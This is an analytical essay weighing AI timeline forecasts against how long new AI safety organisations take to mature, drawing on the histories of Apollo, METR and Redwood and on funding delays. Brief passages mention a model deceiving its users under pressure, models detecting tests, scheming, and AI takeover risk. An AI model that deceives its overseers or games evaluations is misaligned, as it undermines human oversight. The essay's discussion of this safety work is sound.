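A small organisation would find it hard to prepare for both 2027 and 2040. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord proposes that people specialise, while the field as a whole makes sure that somebody is working on each plausible period. In his view, people who are well placed to achieve something now should carry on, but those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to become influential over a decade, should not give it up because AI might arrive first. He thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, when the work could still have been a good bet.

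This conflicts with Zvi Mowshowitz's rule that a good plan must work in 2027 and still have a fallback if AI comes later. Ord applies that standard to the whole field, so a project that would fail in 2027 can be a good one as long as other people are preparing for 2027. His approach works because effort has diminishing returns. The tenth group to lobby for the same bill adds much less than the first, so even someone who thinks an early date is more likely may do more good by preparing for a neglected later one.

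But planners need to know which dates are neglected. Ord believes that governments do far too little about the possibility of early TAI, while AI safety professionals already hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. He is unsure, because it is hard to see the full range of work. One reader of his essay disagreed, arguing that the field spends too little on delaying AI and that much of its research on problems other than alignment tacitly assumes there will be plenty of time to use the results. Both could be right, because people can talk constantly about early TAI while working on projects that will only be useful if it arrives late.

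Individual founders cannot settle this, but large funders can see many more projects and could publish a breakdown of their grants by when each is meant to produce results. Without such figures, everyone may respond to the same forecast at once. If most of the field had dropped slow projects after the November forecasts and TAI then took until 2035, the field would have to rebuild much of that capacity from scratch.

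### Whether work for early dates is useful later

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Ord's essay that he agreed with much of it but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. Two of his reasons were that effort matters more if AI arrives early, and that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. If so, preparing for 2027 also partly prepares for 2035, and there is less need for a separate group to plan for later dates.

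He is clearly right about some kinds of work. A team that learns to inspect AI companies in 2027 will still know how to do it in 2032. A method for monitoring AI agents may need updating but will not have to be reinvented. An institute that expects its first results in 2032, however, will have nothing to offer if transformative AI arrives in 2027.

The argument is weaker where an organisation depends on today's conditions. Contacts in one administration lose their value when it leaves office, and tests written for one generation of models go out of date. Some work aimed at early dates also does harm if transformative AI arrives late. A campaign that tells the public to expect disaster in 2027 will find it harder to get people to listen in 2030. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small, though he wants people to keep them in mind.

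A series of quick projects also cannot replace everything that grows slowly. Seventeen one-year campaigns would not have produced Giving What We Can, because its members joined something they expected to last. Greenblatt's own favourite counterargument is about work to make the future as good as possible, beyond avoiding catastrophe. Some people think this work deserves a large share of all effort and achieves more if AI comes late. He was very unsure but did not agree with either claim.

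A new organisation can get some of both benefits if it does something useful in its first year and keeps enough money and goodwill to continue. This approach suits evaluators and training programmes better than basic research institutes, which have little to offer early on.

In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He would probably give higher figures now. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below the estimates that followed METR's study of Anthropic.

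### Whether the November evidence narrows the range

Ord gave his latest known forecast in July, four months before that study, and does not appear to have responded to the study publicly. In July he said he could not rule out TAI within nine months, or by April 2027. The new evidence therefore makes an outcome he already thought possible more likely, but it is unclear how much he should change his forecast.

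Cotra's views have changed a lot since the 2023 forecast that Ord used. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. She does not treat the evidence as conclusive, and told Mother Jones that the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence.

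A forecast can also move earlier and still cover a wide range of dates. Even the November forecast leaves a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives after 2027 or never. As Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* on thezvi, it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but people should treat it as a possibility rather than the expected outcome.

How much the range of dates should narrow depends on the milestone. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards an earlier date for AI fully automating AI research, but only moderately towards progress then continuing to accelerate to superintelligence.

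He describes the process as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. On the second step, progress has roughly doubled in speed without running into a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strictest views he had seen from economists. A shortage could still come later, and some improvements may work only on much larger models, which companies cannot train without more chips. In a revised version six days later, Davidson stressed that the evidence does make an intelligence explosion more likely, and that many people had missed this. His analysis gives founders strong reason to narrow the range towards early dates if their work must come before a SAR, but less reason if their deadline is TAI.

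Differences in forecasters' track records also challenge Ord's first premise, that experts who disagree deserve similar weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, as did the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who took what they predicted for the next six months and expected it within six to 18 months would have done well.

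This is a good reason to give late forecasters less weight than Ord does, though predicting 18 months of progress is not the same as predicting when AI will transform the world. Even Todd's correction leaves a wide range of dates. If the correction also holds over years, Amodei's January 2025 prediction would come true between 2026 and the end of 2033.

Ord could also shorten his timelines a lot without reversing his advice. If he tripled his chance of TAI by the end of 2028 to about 30%, the organisation that needs two years would keep 70% of its value on his simple measure. To be worth founding, it would have to be about 1.4 times as good as a quick alternative, up from 1.1. An organisation ten times as good would be worth founding until the chance of being too late reached 90%. Most founders are at least as uncertain about the size of that advantage as they are about when TAI will arrive.

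## How long new AI safety organisations take to become useful

The calculations so far have used round figures of two, four or five years for an organisation to mature. Real organisations vary more than that. Among seven with reasonably firm dates, the fastest produced something notable within about five months, and the slowest may have taken almost four years before others clearly built on its work.

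### Seven histories

Apollo Research has published the most detailed record. Hobbhahn and his colleagues launched it at the end of May 2023 with enough money to begin but a $1.4 million gap in their first-year budget, according to *Announcing Apollo Research*. Open Philanthropy awarded it a start-up grant of $1,535,480 the following month (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023). Apollo advertised jobs for evaluators with target start dates between September and November (Apollo Research, 2023).

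By the beginning of November, five months after the launch, the team had prepared a demonstration for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. It showed a language model under pressure deceiving the people it was working for. Apollo Research (2024) reported that key decision-makers saw the demonstration and that the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission referred to it in a speech. By the end of May 2024 there were firmer signs of influence than this attention. The UK's AI Safety Institute had hired Apollo to build tests for deception, and OpenAI had asked it to look for weaknesses in a service for customising models before release. Apollo therefore matured within 12 months of its launch.

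METR started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group. ARC hired Beth Barnes in 2022, and her team explored how outsiders could test the most advanced models, according to Pulse Augur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. In March 2023 the team reported on its evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude. That September, METR argued for responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to particular safeguards if its models become dangerous enough. By May 2024 at least one AI company had such a policy, and Apollo was advising it on the section about deceptive models. METR may not have been the only influence on the company's decision to adopt one.

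The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Nobody had run such a body before, but on its first anniversary it described a working programme of tests for dangerous capabilities. A network of similar institutes from several countries also met in San Francisco in November 2024. Private founders should not expect to match this pace, because a government can give a new body staff, money and authority almost at once.

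Redwood Research started in 2021. It published its paper on AI control in December 2023, according to Luthien's *Theory of change* (2026). Luthien was founded in 2024 to turn that research into software, which is evidence that others acted on it. Redwood had done other research before the paper, so these dates probably make it look slower to become useful than it was.

MATS also started in 2021. In 2023 some of its scholars published a paper on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding recognisable concepts inside a model, and by May 2024 researchers at Apollo were developing the method further. The AI Futures Project started in 2024 and published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. People have since written millions of words arguing about the scenario, but it is hard to identify a decision that it changed.

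The last of the seven, Catalyze Impact, is an incubator and a more ordinary case. It had $30,000 of seed money in August 2023 and planned to start its first programme in early 2024, according to its *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*. It later moved the planned start to the second quarter, but the programme ran from November 2024 to February 2025.

| Organisation | Start | First notable output | Months to output | Others had acted on its work by | Months to that date |
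|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | May 2023 | Deception demonstration, November 2023 | 5 | May 2024 | 12 |
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by November 2024 | Up to 12 | November 2024 | 12 |
| Catalyze Impact | August 2023 | First incubation programme, November 2024 | 15 | February 2025 | 18 |
| METR | 2022 | Report on GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023 | 3–14 | May 2024 | 17–28 |
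| MATS | 2021 | Scholars' paper on sparse autoencoders, 2023 | 13–35 | May 2024 | 29–40 |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | AI control paper, December 2023 | 24–35 | End of 2024 | 36–47 |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 4–15 | Unclear | Unclear |

Where only the year of founding is known, the table gives a range. The last column may overstate the time to maturity, since others may have acted on an organisation's work before the first dated sign that they had. But most of the starting dates are too late, which understates it, because time to maturity begins with the decision to found, and all of these founders decided some time before they launched or received money. For a capable private team, 12 to 18 months from launch seems a reasonable estimate, though some may take much longer.

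Much of the variation comes from the type of work. Apollo's evaluators had government and company clients within a year. Its interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, had the same leaders and funders, but spent about nine months trying to build a new framework from scratch and got mostly negative results. They had also tried the method on large models before they understood it on small ones. By December 2024 they were developing another method but still testing it on toy problems, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024). A founder can therefore learn more from groups doing similar work than from the table's average.

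### What the sample hides

Anyone compiling such a table will choose well-known organisations. The 2025 count of the field, which earlier sections used for growth rates, gives some idea of how unusual these are. Its compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then guessed the number of full-time staff at each from its website and LinkedIn page. The count came to 70 technical organisations with 645 staff and 45 non-technical ones with 489, or about 1,100 people in total. The same person had estimated 400 people in 2022.

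Twenty-five of the technical organisations date from 2023 or 2024. Their median size in the count was three people, and only six had ten or more. The AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo were the three largest of the ten from 2023. Small groups can have influence too, but a founder who expects to follow Apollo's path expects to do better than most groups that started when Apollo did.

These numbers are rough. One research group appears twice. Many Chinese groups are missing, and a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18 when the count listed ten. The compiler also assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so the count includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. This makes the early field look too big and staff growth look too slow. Estimates for past years also tend to rise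 when the compiler finds groups that had already been working for some time. One reader inferred from these revisions that the 2025 total might be too low by 50–100%.

The count is least informative about failure. Only three of the 70 technical entries have a closing date, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (after 19 years), an alignment group at New York University, and the technical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (after 24 years), which continued as an advocacy organisation. None was a small start-up that ran out of money after a year. Some start-ups have surely failed that way, but a group that closed before it published anything is hard to find with a web search, so three closures out of 70 does not establish a 4% failure rate.

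Catalyze's plan for its pilot offers a rough substitute for a base rate. Catalyze aimed for at least 30% of the organisations it incubated to raise more than $1 million within a year, so it could meet its target even if 70% did not. It also thought there was a medium to high likelihood that a significant portion would fail to have a big impact, perhaps because the co-founders did not get on or their research proved less useful than expected. Catalyze was trying to raise money for the idea, so it had a reason to be optimistic.

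The founders in the table had also done much of the work before their organisations existed. Many of Apollo's first seven or so staff had worked together and already agreed on a research agenda. ARC gave METR an institution and a reputation. Kokotajlo had been revising his forecasts since at least 2022, two years before the AI Futures Project started. Someone who begins in December 2026 without colleagues or a plan will need extra time to find colleagues and make a plan. Their timeline may be closer to that of Formation Research's founder, whose search for a team was slow, than to Hobbhahn's.

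Some organisations also choose work whose results are slow to appear. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems cooperate, says in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that its projects typically take years to have a measurable impact and that many of its grants had not finished. It therefore reported mainly on its activities. Funders cannot easily tell whether an organisation in this position is having an effect that isn't visible yet or no effect at all.

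### What incubators have achieved

Incubators try to shorten the early stages that the table leaves out. Catalyze originally wanted $635,000 to bring up to 20 people to London, and would have run a reduced version for $260,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and received around 130 expressions of interest. It went ahead with an adjusted programme in which participants first tried out possible co-founders online, then built their organisations in London with advice from mentors and introductions to funders. Eleven organisations took part.

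Afterwards, the participants estimated that the programme had brought their founding forward by about 11 months on average. That would be a large gain from a programme that lasted about three months. But they had to guess how long they would have taken without it, and people who have just finished an intensive course alongside supportive colleagues are likely to overestimate its effect. Catalyze had no comparison group of rejected applicants. The estimate also measures progress towards founding an organisation, which may come long before anyone acts on its work.

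The money the groups raised is a firmer measure. When Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven, most gave a sum they hoped to raise. Luthien wanted $500,000 and soon had nearly $190,000. Wiser Human, which models how AI agents might cause harm, wanted $400,000 and had received $15,000 from Catalyze's network of funders. Two other founders, who had separately asked for $100,000 and $400,000 to automate safety research, formed Coordinal Research together and secured $110,000. Catalyze chose these three as promising examples, yet none was then close to $1 million. One of Coordinal's founders still could not imagine the organisation existing without the programme.

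Seven months after the pilot ended, the 2025 field count included only one of the eleven, Luthien, with a staff of one. The compiler may have missed the others, and several worked on subjects not usually considered AI safety research, such as recording mouse brains. By early 2026 Luthien had become a public benefit corporation with a second co-founder. From January to April it took part in another accelerator, Seldon Lab, where the two founders were working out how to turn Redwood's research into software companies could use. They were still inviting readers to challenge their basic assumptions more than a year after Catalyze's programme began.

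TamperSec, another of the eleven, shows how hard it is to credit any one incubator. Its founder had been working full time since September 2024 on a secure box that detects tampering with AI chips, and had built two versions by early 2025. Catalyze was one of four programmes and funders that had supported the work. Catalyze's funders or staff evidently still saw enough promise to continue, because Catalyze Impact (2025) was hiring to expand its incubation work in autumn 2025.

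Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organisations, will run a residency for founders from January 11 to July 2, 2027. Applications closed on November 15. It will take three to six teams and give each one desks for up to four people, a staff member who helps with decisions, and introductions to possible hires and funders. It provides no money, legal home or back-office support. Constellation wants founders who have already settled on what to build and tested the plan on people who know the subject, and it expects most of them to have funding. The residency could speed up an existing team, but it will do little for someone still looking for an idea.

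The residency has six places, so it will strengthen at most six organisations by July. A second cohort would presumably finish in 2028.

### How long money takes to arrive

How long a founder waits for a grant depends on the funder. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Manifund can make grants within days because it lets individual grantmakers decide alone. BlueDot Impact also makes fast grants to new projects. Together they expected to give away about $10 million in 2026, roughly 1% of the amount projected for Coefficient Giving, which finds most of its grants through its own research. At Hobbhahn's suggested $100,000–300,000 per person, $10 million would support between 33 and 100 people for a year, or about 11 to 33 new groups of three. To continue after that, the groups would need to find larger funders before the money ran out.

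The Survival and Flourishing Fund is slower. Its 2026 rounds closed between April and July, and it planned to announce recommendations between September and November. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives new projects and individuals $5,000–200,000, warned of delays while it reorganised. A founder who depended on either fund could easily wait four months before hiring anyone.

Lightcone Commons, a new platform backed by Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others, aims to shorten the wait for funding. Applications to its first round closed on August 23, with recommendations due two months later, on October 23. It plans four rounds a year, open to any nonprofit, company or individual. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. Evaluators rank the projects, and donors choose whose rankings to follow. According to *Lightcone Commons*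 (2026), evaluators receive 2% of any money donors send through their rankings, and can use it to pay others for research. This should attract more people to vetting projects, which too few people do now, but it also gives evaluators a reason to please the largest donors.

Fast funding decisions do not help applicants who are turned down. The UK AI Security Institute says its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first round of research grants, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. That is a success rate of at most 7.5%. Many applicants were presumably established researchers at universities, so a new organisation would probably have worse odds in a similar competition.

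Anthropic's stock market listing less than three weeks ago has probably not yet made any of this easier, because many employees cannot give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Before the listing, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, because many staff thought the company would become much more valuable. They may keep their shares even after the restrictions end. Organisations that could benefit are also wary of relying on one source of wealth after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to the field.

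If an employee donates shares in April 2027 and a funder then takes two to five months to choose recipients, a new group would get the money between June and September and would still have to hire people. Established funders could make grants sooner by spending their reserves now in the expectation of new donations. But founders cannot count on that, and most who start before the summer will need other funding.

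Fundraising continues to take up time after the first grant. Apollo's leaders spent much more time on it in the first year than they had expected, and at 18 months it was still their main unsolved problem. They tried to keep at least six months of expenses in the bank, and by then usually had nine. This gave them some security, but they could rarely plan more than a year ahead, and every new application took time from research and management.

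### Hiring, legal status and access to models

Slow fundraising also delayed Apollo's hiring. In its first year it lost some exceptional candidates to industry because it could not promise them a job quickly enough or match the salaries they expected. It still grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. New employees were typically ready to work on its main projects within one or two weeks, compared with the couple of months that Hobbhahn had described as normal in most industries. Apollo attributed this to procedures it had prepared before it grew. Many of its recruits presumably also knew the field already, so a group that hires beginners would find this pace hard to match.

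Apollo could probably have avoided other delays, which weren't caused by a shortage of money. For the first six months it kept its interpretability research private, in case the results helped AI companies build more powerful models, and so missed valuable feedback. It had no official advisers for most of its first year. It also set out to show from start to finish how training could make a model deceptive, then drastically reduced the project when it proved too large.

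Waiting for legal independence, by contrast, seems to have delayed almost no useful work. Apollo planned to leave its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, after 6 to 12 months, but announced the move in January 2026, almost 32 months after its launch (Apollo Research, 2026). By then it had built tests for the UK's AI Safety Institute and worked with several AI companies. METR's team likewise reported on GPT-4 almost nine months before becoming a separate nonprofit. Founders with a willing host can arrange independence later.

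Access to models is a more serious constraint for organisations that test them. When METR's team evaluated GPT-4, OpenAI had not let the team fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), so the team could have missed abilities that fine-tuning would bring out. Companies have since given trusted evaluators much more access, but evaluators now want more too, because a model that behaves well in a brief test may have detected the test. In October 2026 Apollo Research argued that evaluators would need deep and lasting access from inside the companies to check whether models are scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims).

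The following month Apollo Research announced a pilot in which six evaluators will spend four months examining training, testing and internal use at OpenAI. This came about 41 months after Apollo's launch. METR's comparable access at Anthropic came roughly four years after Barnes joined ARC. Both groups first gained the companies' trust through years of more limited work. A new group has no obvious way to do the same in one year, unless a law gives evaluators a right of entry or the group recruits people the companies already trust.

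Most other organisations do not face this wait. A group that studies published models or writes policy can begin without anyone's permission. For example, the control research that Luthien wants to turn into software was public before Luthien existed. For such groups, the slowest step after hiring is more likely to be persuading a busy company or government to use their work.

### Whether AI tools shorten the wait

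The table's figures might be too pessimistic, because all of these organisations reached maturity with weaker AI tools. AI has since become much better at the tasks that fill a new organisation's first months, such as writing code and preparing applications. By the end of 2024, Apollo had found that language models substantially sped up building and running its evaluations, and it planned to automate more of this work.

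In early 2025 Lyra Research, one of the two ventures behind Coordinal, predicted that within six months it would largely be possible to automate most engineering and research. More than a year after that deadline, OpenAI's agents still failed on about half of the short research tasks they were given. The founder of the other venture expected more than 99% of its employees to be AIs. Such a workforce may still come about, but both ventures had to look for a co-founder and seed money.

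Two 2026 studies of programmers help explain why faster work need not mean faster results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they proposed doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. But a proposed change is only an intermediate step. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads did not keep up. A new organisation reaches maturity when others use its work, so downloads are the most relevant of these measures for a founder.

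An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that an organisation would take 18 months to mature without AI, and spends nine of them producing its first useful work and nine waiting for money, staff and access. If AI speeds up only the production, the new total is

months to maturity = waiting time + production time ÷ speed-up

If the full 180% increase in activity carried through to finished work, production would be 2.8 times as fast. It would take 3.2 months, and the organisation would mature in just over 12. If production sped up only by the 30% increase in releases, it would take 6.9 months and the total would be almost 16, so the tools would save about two months instead of six. Both totals include nine months of waiting, which faster production would not shorten.

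The example is probably too pessimistic for a group that needs little except code. A founder with capable agents may need fewer staff, and therefore less money and less time to recruit, which would shorten the wait. Two people might now be able to build and test a monitoring tool that would once have needed a team of eight. But most of the extra activity at software companies did not lead to releases, even though those companies already have customers and managers. A new organisation still has to find people who will use its work.

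Funders and companies can also use AI to read applications and check results, which might shorten the waits that founders cannot control. But AI makes it easier to write a plausible application, so grantmakers may have more to read and take longer to decide. Access to a company's internal models depends on trust between people, and there is little sign that AI has made that trust quicker to build.

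## Whether effort counts for more if AI arrives early

An organisation that is founded in January 2027 and takes 18 months to mature will have no influence on what companies and governments decide before the middle of 2028. How much this matters depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive early, and on how much good the organisation could have done in that case. Forecasters mostly argue about the probability. The second factor is leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives at a given date.

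To value a plan, one multiplies the two for each possible date and adds up the results:

value of a plan = Σ P(date) × leverage of the plan at that date

Suppose that transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving before 2029 and a 75% chance of arriving later. A quick project does four units of good if AI comes early and one if it comes late. A slow project does nothing if AI comes early and two units of good if it comes late. The expected value of the quick project is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 units, and that of the slow project is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 units. The quick project is worth more, even though AI is three times as likely to come late as early.

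Ord's 20% discount on a five-year project in *Broad Timelines* accounts only for the risk of finishing too late. He adds in the same essay that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than that risk.

### Reasons to give early dates more weight

If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them counts for more. Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose 100 people think AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2028 or the end of 2030. If they split the next two years evenly between preparing for each date, each gets 100 person-years of work. The late date then gets another 200 in 2029 and 2030, when nobody can prepare for 2028 any more. To give both dates the same work, all 100 people would have to spend the next two years on the early one.

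Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built a model of this effect. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the model assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and the value of one more researcher falls in proportion to the total. Cotton-Barratt compared work on AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work on AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("later"):

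value of work on soon ÷ value of work on later = (ratio of probabilities, soon to later) × (ratio of relevance, soon to later) × (ratio of total work, later to soon)

Relevance here means how useful today's work will turn out to be. A handful of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, which implies that extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later case, even though the early case seemed much less likely.

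A second version of the model reverses the result by assuming that work done today mainly attracts more work later, at an exponential rate. The value of further work then depends on how much each case has already received, and by the median estimate the later case had received three times as much as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable. The choice of version matters to founders because a research group resembles the first and a training programme resembles the second.

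The estimates are weak. Multiplying the lowest answers to the first version's three questions gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. "Soon" also meant any time up to 2035, which covers most of the dates founders now debate.

Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that early dates are easier to plan for, since people can already name the likely companies, methods and politicians. It is also easier to switch from an early plan to a late one than the reverse, because someone who prepared for 2035 may not have time to change plans if AI arrives in 2028. Delaney makes an exception for community building, which takes years and can't be rushed at the end.

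The argument from neglect has probably weakened since Delaney made it. Altman, Amodei and several state legislators have now published proposals for pacing AI, so a new advocacy group would be joining more people who already do similar work. But people who can inspect an AI company in depth are still scarce.

### Reasons to give late dates more weight

Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* advised putting growth first and leaving most direct research until later. At the time, surveyed experts' median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040. Research on a distant danger can easily address the wrong problem, and Ord thought it plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Effort spent on growth could be worth ten times as much, because it had decades to compound. Much less time is left now, so the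 same reasoning favours direct work unless one expects transformative AI to arrive late.

One of Delaney's reasons for planning for late dates is that many people in the field are junior and will have more influence in ten years. Another is that some work, perhaps including some international agreements, has to happen in sequence. Ord was less certain about this in 2014, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. Politics may be a further reason, since a group that lobbies for federal rules may achieve little before January 2029 if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen.

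Two of Delaney's other reasons depend on how likely people think catastrophe is. Those who think it unlikely overall may believe that most of the danger lies in AI arriving unusually early, so they should work on that scenario. If they think catastrophe is very likely, they may see hope only if AI comes late, and should work on the late scenario instead.

Both follow from the assumption that effort achieves most when the probability of catastrophe is close to 50%. On the S-shaped logistic curve that Delaney mentions, a little extra effort changes that probability, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p). Take an optimist who puts the risk at 40% if AI comes early and 5% if it comes late. The products are 0.24 and 0.05, so the same effort does about five times as much good in the early case. For a pessimist who puts the risks at 97% and 60%, the products are 0.03 and 0.24, so it does about eight times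 as much good in the late case. A high estimate of the danger is therefore not necessarily a reason to focus on early dates.

Delaney finds the reasons to plan for early dates slightly stronger overall and suggests using the 30th-percentile date, by which AI has an estimated 30% chance of having arrived. That date is around March 2029 in Ryan Greenblatt's spring forecast for fully automated AI research, if the probability between his 25% and 50% dates is spread evenly. An organisation that matured in July 2028 would have about eight months to work before then. The same calculation with Ord's forecast for transformative AI gives mid-2033, which would leave five years.

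Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and accepts that in theory one should weigh every date. Planning for a single date also has the same problem as planning for the median, because a project that would finish a month after that date looks worthless. Delaney's advice to specialise is more useful. Delaney says that people at leading AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all believe the same forecast.

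### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published by Forethought in January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned the usual preference for focusing on scenarios where AI arrives early. They considered three dates by which AI research might be fully automated.

| Automated by the end of | Likely leader | Conditions at the time |
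|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A leading US company of today | Little AI adoption outside software; no binding international agreements; very fast progress afterwards |
| 2035 | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project; possibly China | AI has had a decade to spread through the economy; slower progress afterwards |
| 2045 | The US or China, about equally likely | AI is deeply embedded in society; progress afterwards is probably slower still |

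They then distinguished two ways to do good: making an AI takeover less likely, and improving the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI.

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

Arguments that effort counts for more if AI arrives early usually consider only how much that effort reduces risk. But preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then controls the world. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of clearing each of four further hurdles, assuming the earlier ones had been cleared. They multiplied the four probabilities to get a rough value for the future.

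| Hurdle (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
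| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The future is worth about 30% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on Taylor's numbers, and about 50% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. The 2045 scenario scores lower than the 2035 one mainly because China and other authoritarian governments are more likely to have influence. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. This narrows the gap with 2035 but does not change the order.

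Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two hurdles. If only the first two counted, the 2035 future would be just 4–6% more valuable. Taylor describes the estimates for the last two as guesses whose basis is hard to explain, and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the final one. Both say they could easily have favoured the 2027 scenario on another day. Their formula is more useful than their numbers, because it shows that preventing a takeover is worth more when the rest of the future looks better.

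MacAskill and Taylor still give different advice to different people. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to reduce risk by the extra 30–50% if AI comes early, because capable people will be scarce. Funders probably cannot, since new projects would struggle to absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. If AI comes later, funders can increase their grants gradually. Progress after automation is also likely to be slower, which might give funders time to pay for large numbers of AI workers that humans can still control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

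Earlier models of how fast funders should spend also disagreed. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively recommended that funders spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They were then spending at most 3%. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* described a model in which the best rate stayed at or below 5% even if AI arrived early.

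Founders don't fit neatly into either group. An experienced researcher who takes a job can do useful work in 2027, but one who founds an organisation that January will spend most of the year setting it up. The same person might therefore do best to focus on AI arriving early if they take a job, and on it arriving later if they found an organisation.

For people who want to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour focusing on scenarios where transformative AI is more than ten years away. They think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare, so other improvements are more likely to matter. They are unsure whether those improvements would be easier to make. People would understand the problems better by then, but the AI safety community would probably have less influence over whoever was building the systems.

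### When the important decisions fall

People will make important decisions both before and after AI arrives, but all these arguments treat its arrival as a deadline. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), published in Coefficient Giving's newsletter Multiplier, proposes forecasting when people will make those decisions. It defines a period's "decision importance" as the share of all consequential decisions about AI that falls in that period. Greenblatt endorsed rough estimates of these shares in a conversation with tlevin, who then weighted them by leverage.

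| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage weight | Share × weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13 | 13% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, about 103, so that the shares add up to 100%. The weighting almost triples the share that falls before 2029.

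tlevin's own example is a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that makes a person 40% more effective until the end of 2036. With the unweighted shares, someone who skips the degree can influence 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance by then. Someone who takes it misses the first 15 but gets 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is slightly better. With the weighted shares, skipping it gives 87 points and taking it only about 60.

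The weights are much less certain than this arithmetic suggests. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. Another problem is that the shares describe when people make decisions, but the reasons for the triple weight apply to cases where AI arrives early. A decision made in 2028 gets the triple weight even if AI doesn't arrive until 2035, by which time many more people could have worked on the problem.

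### A founder's break-even point

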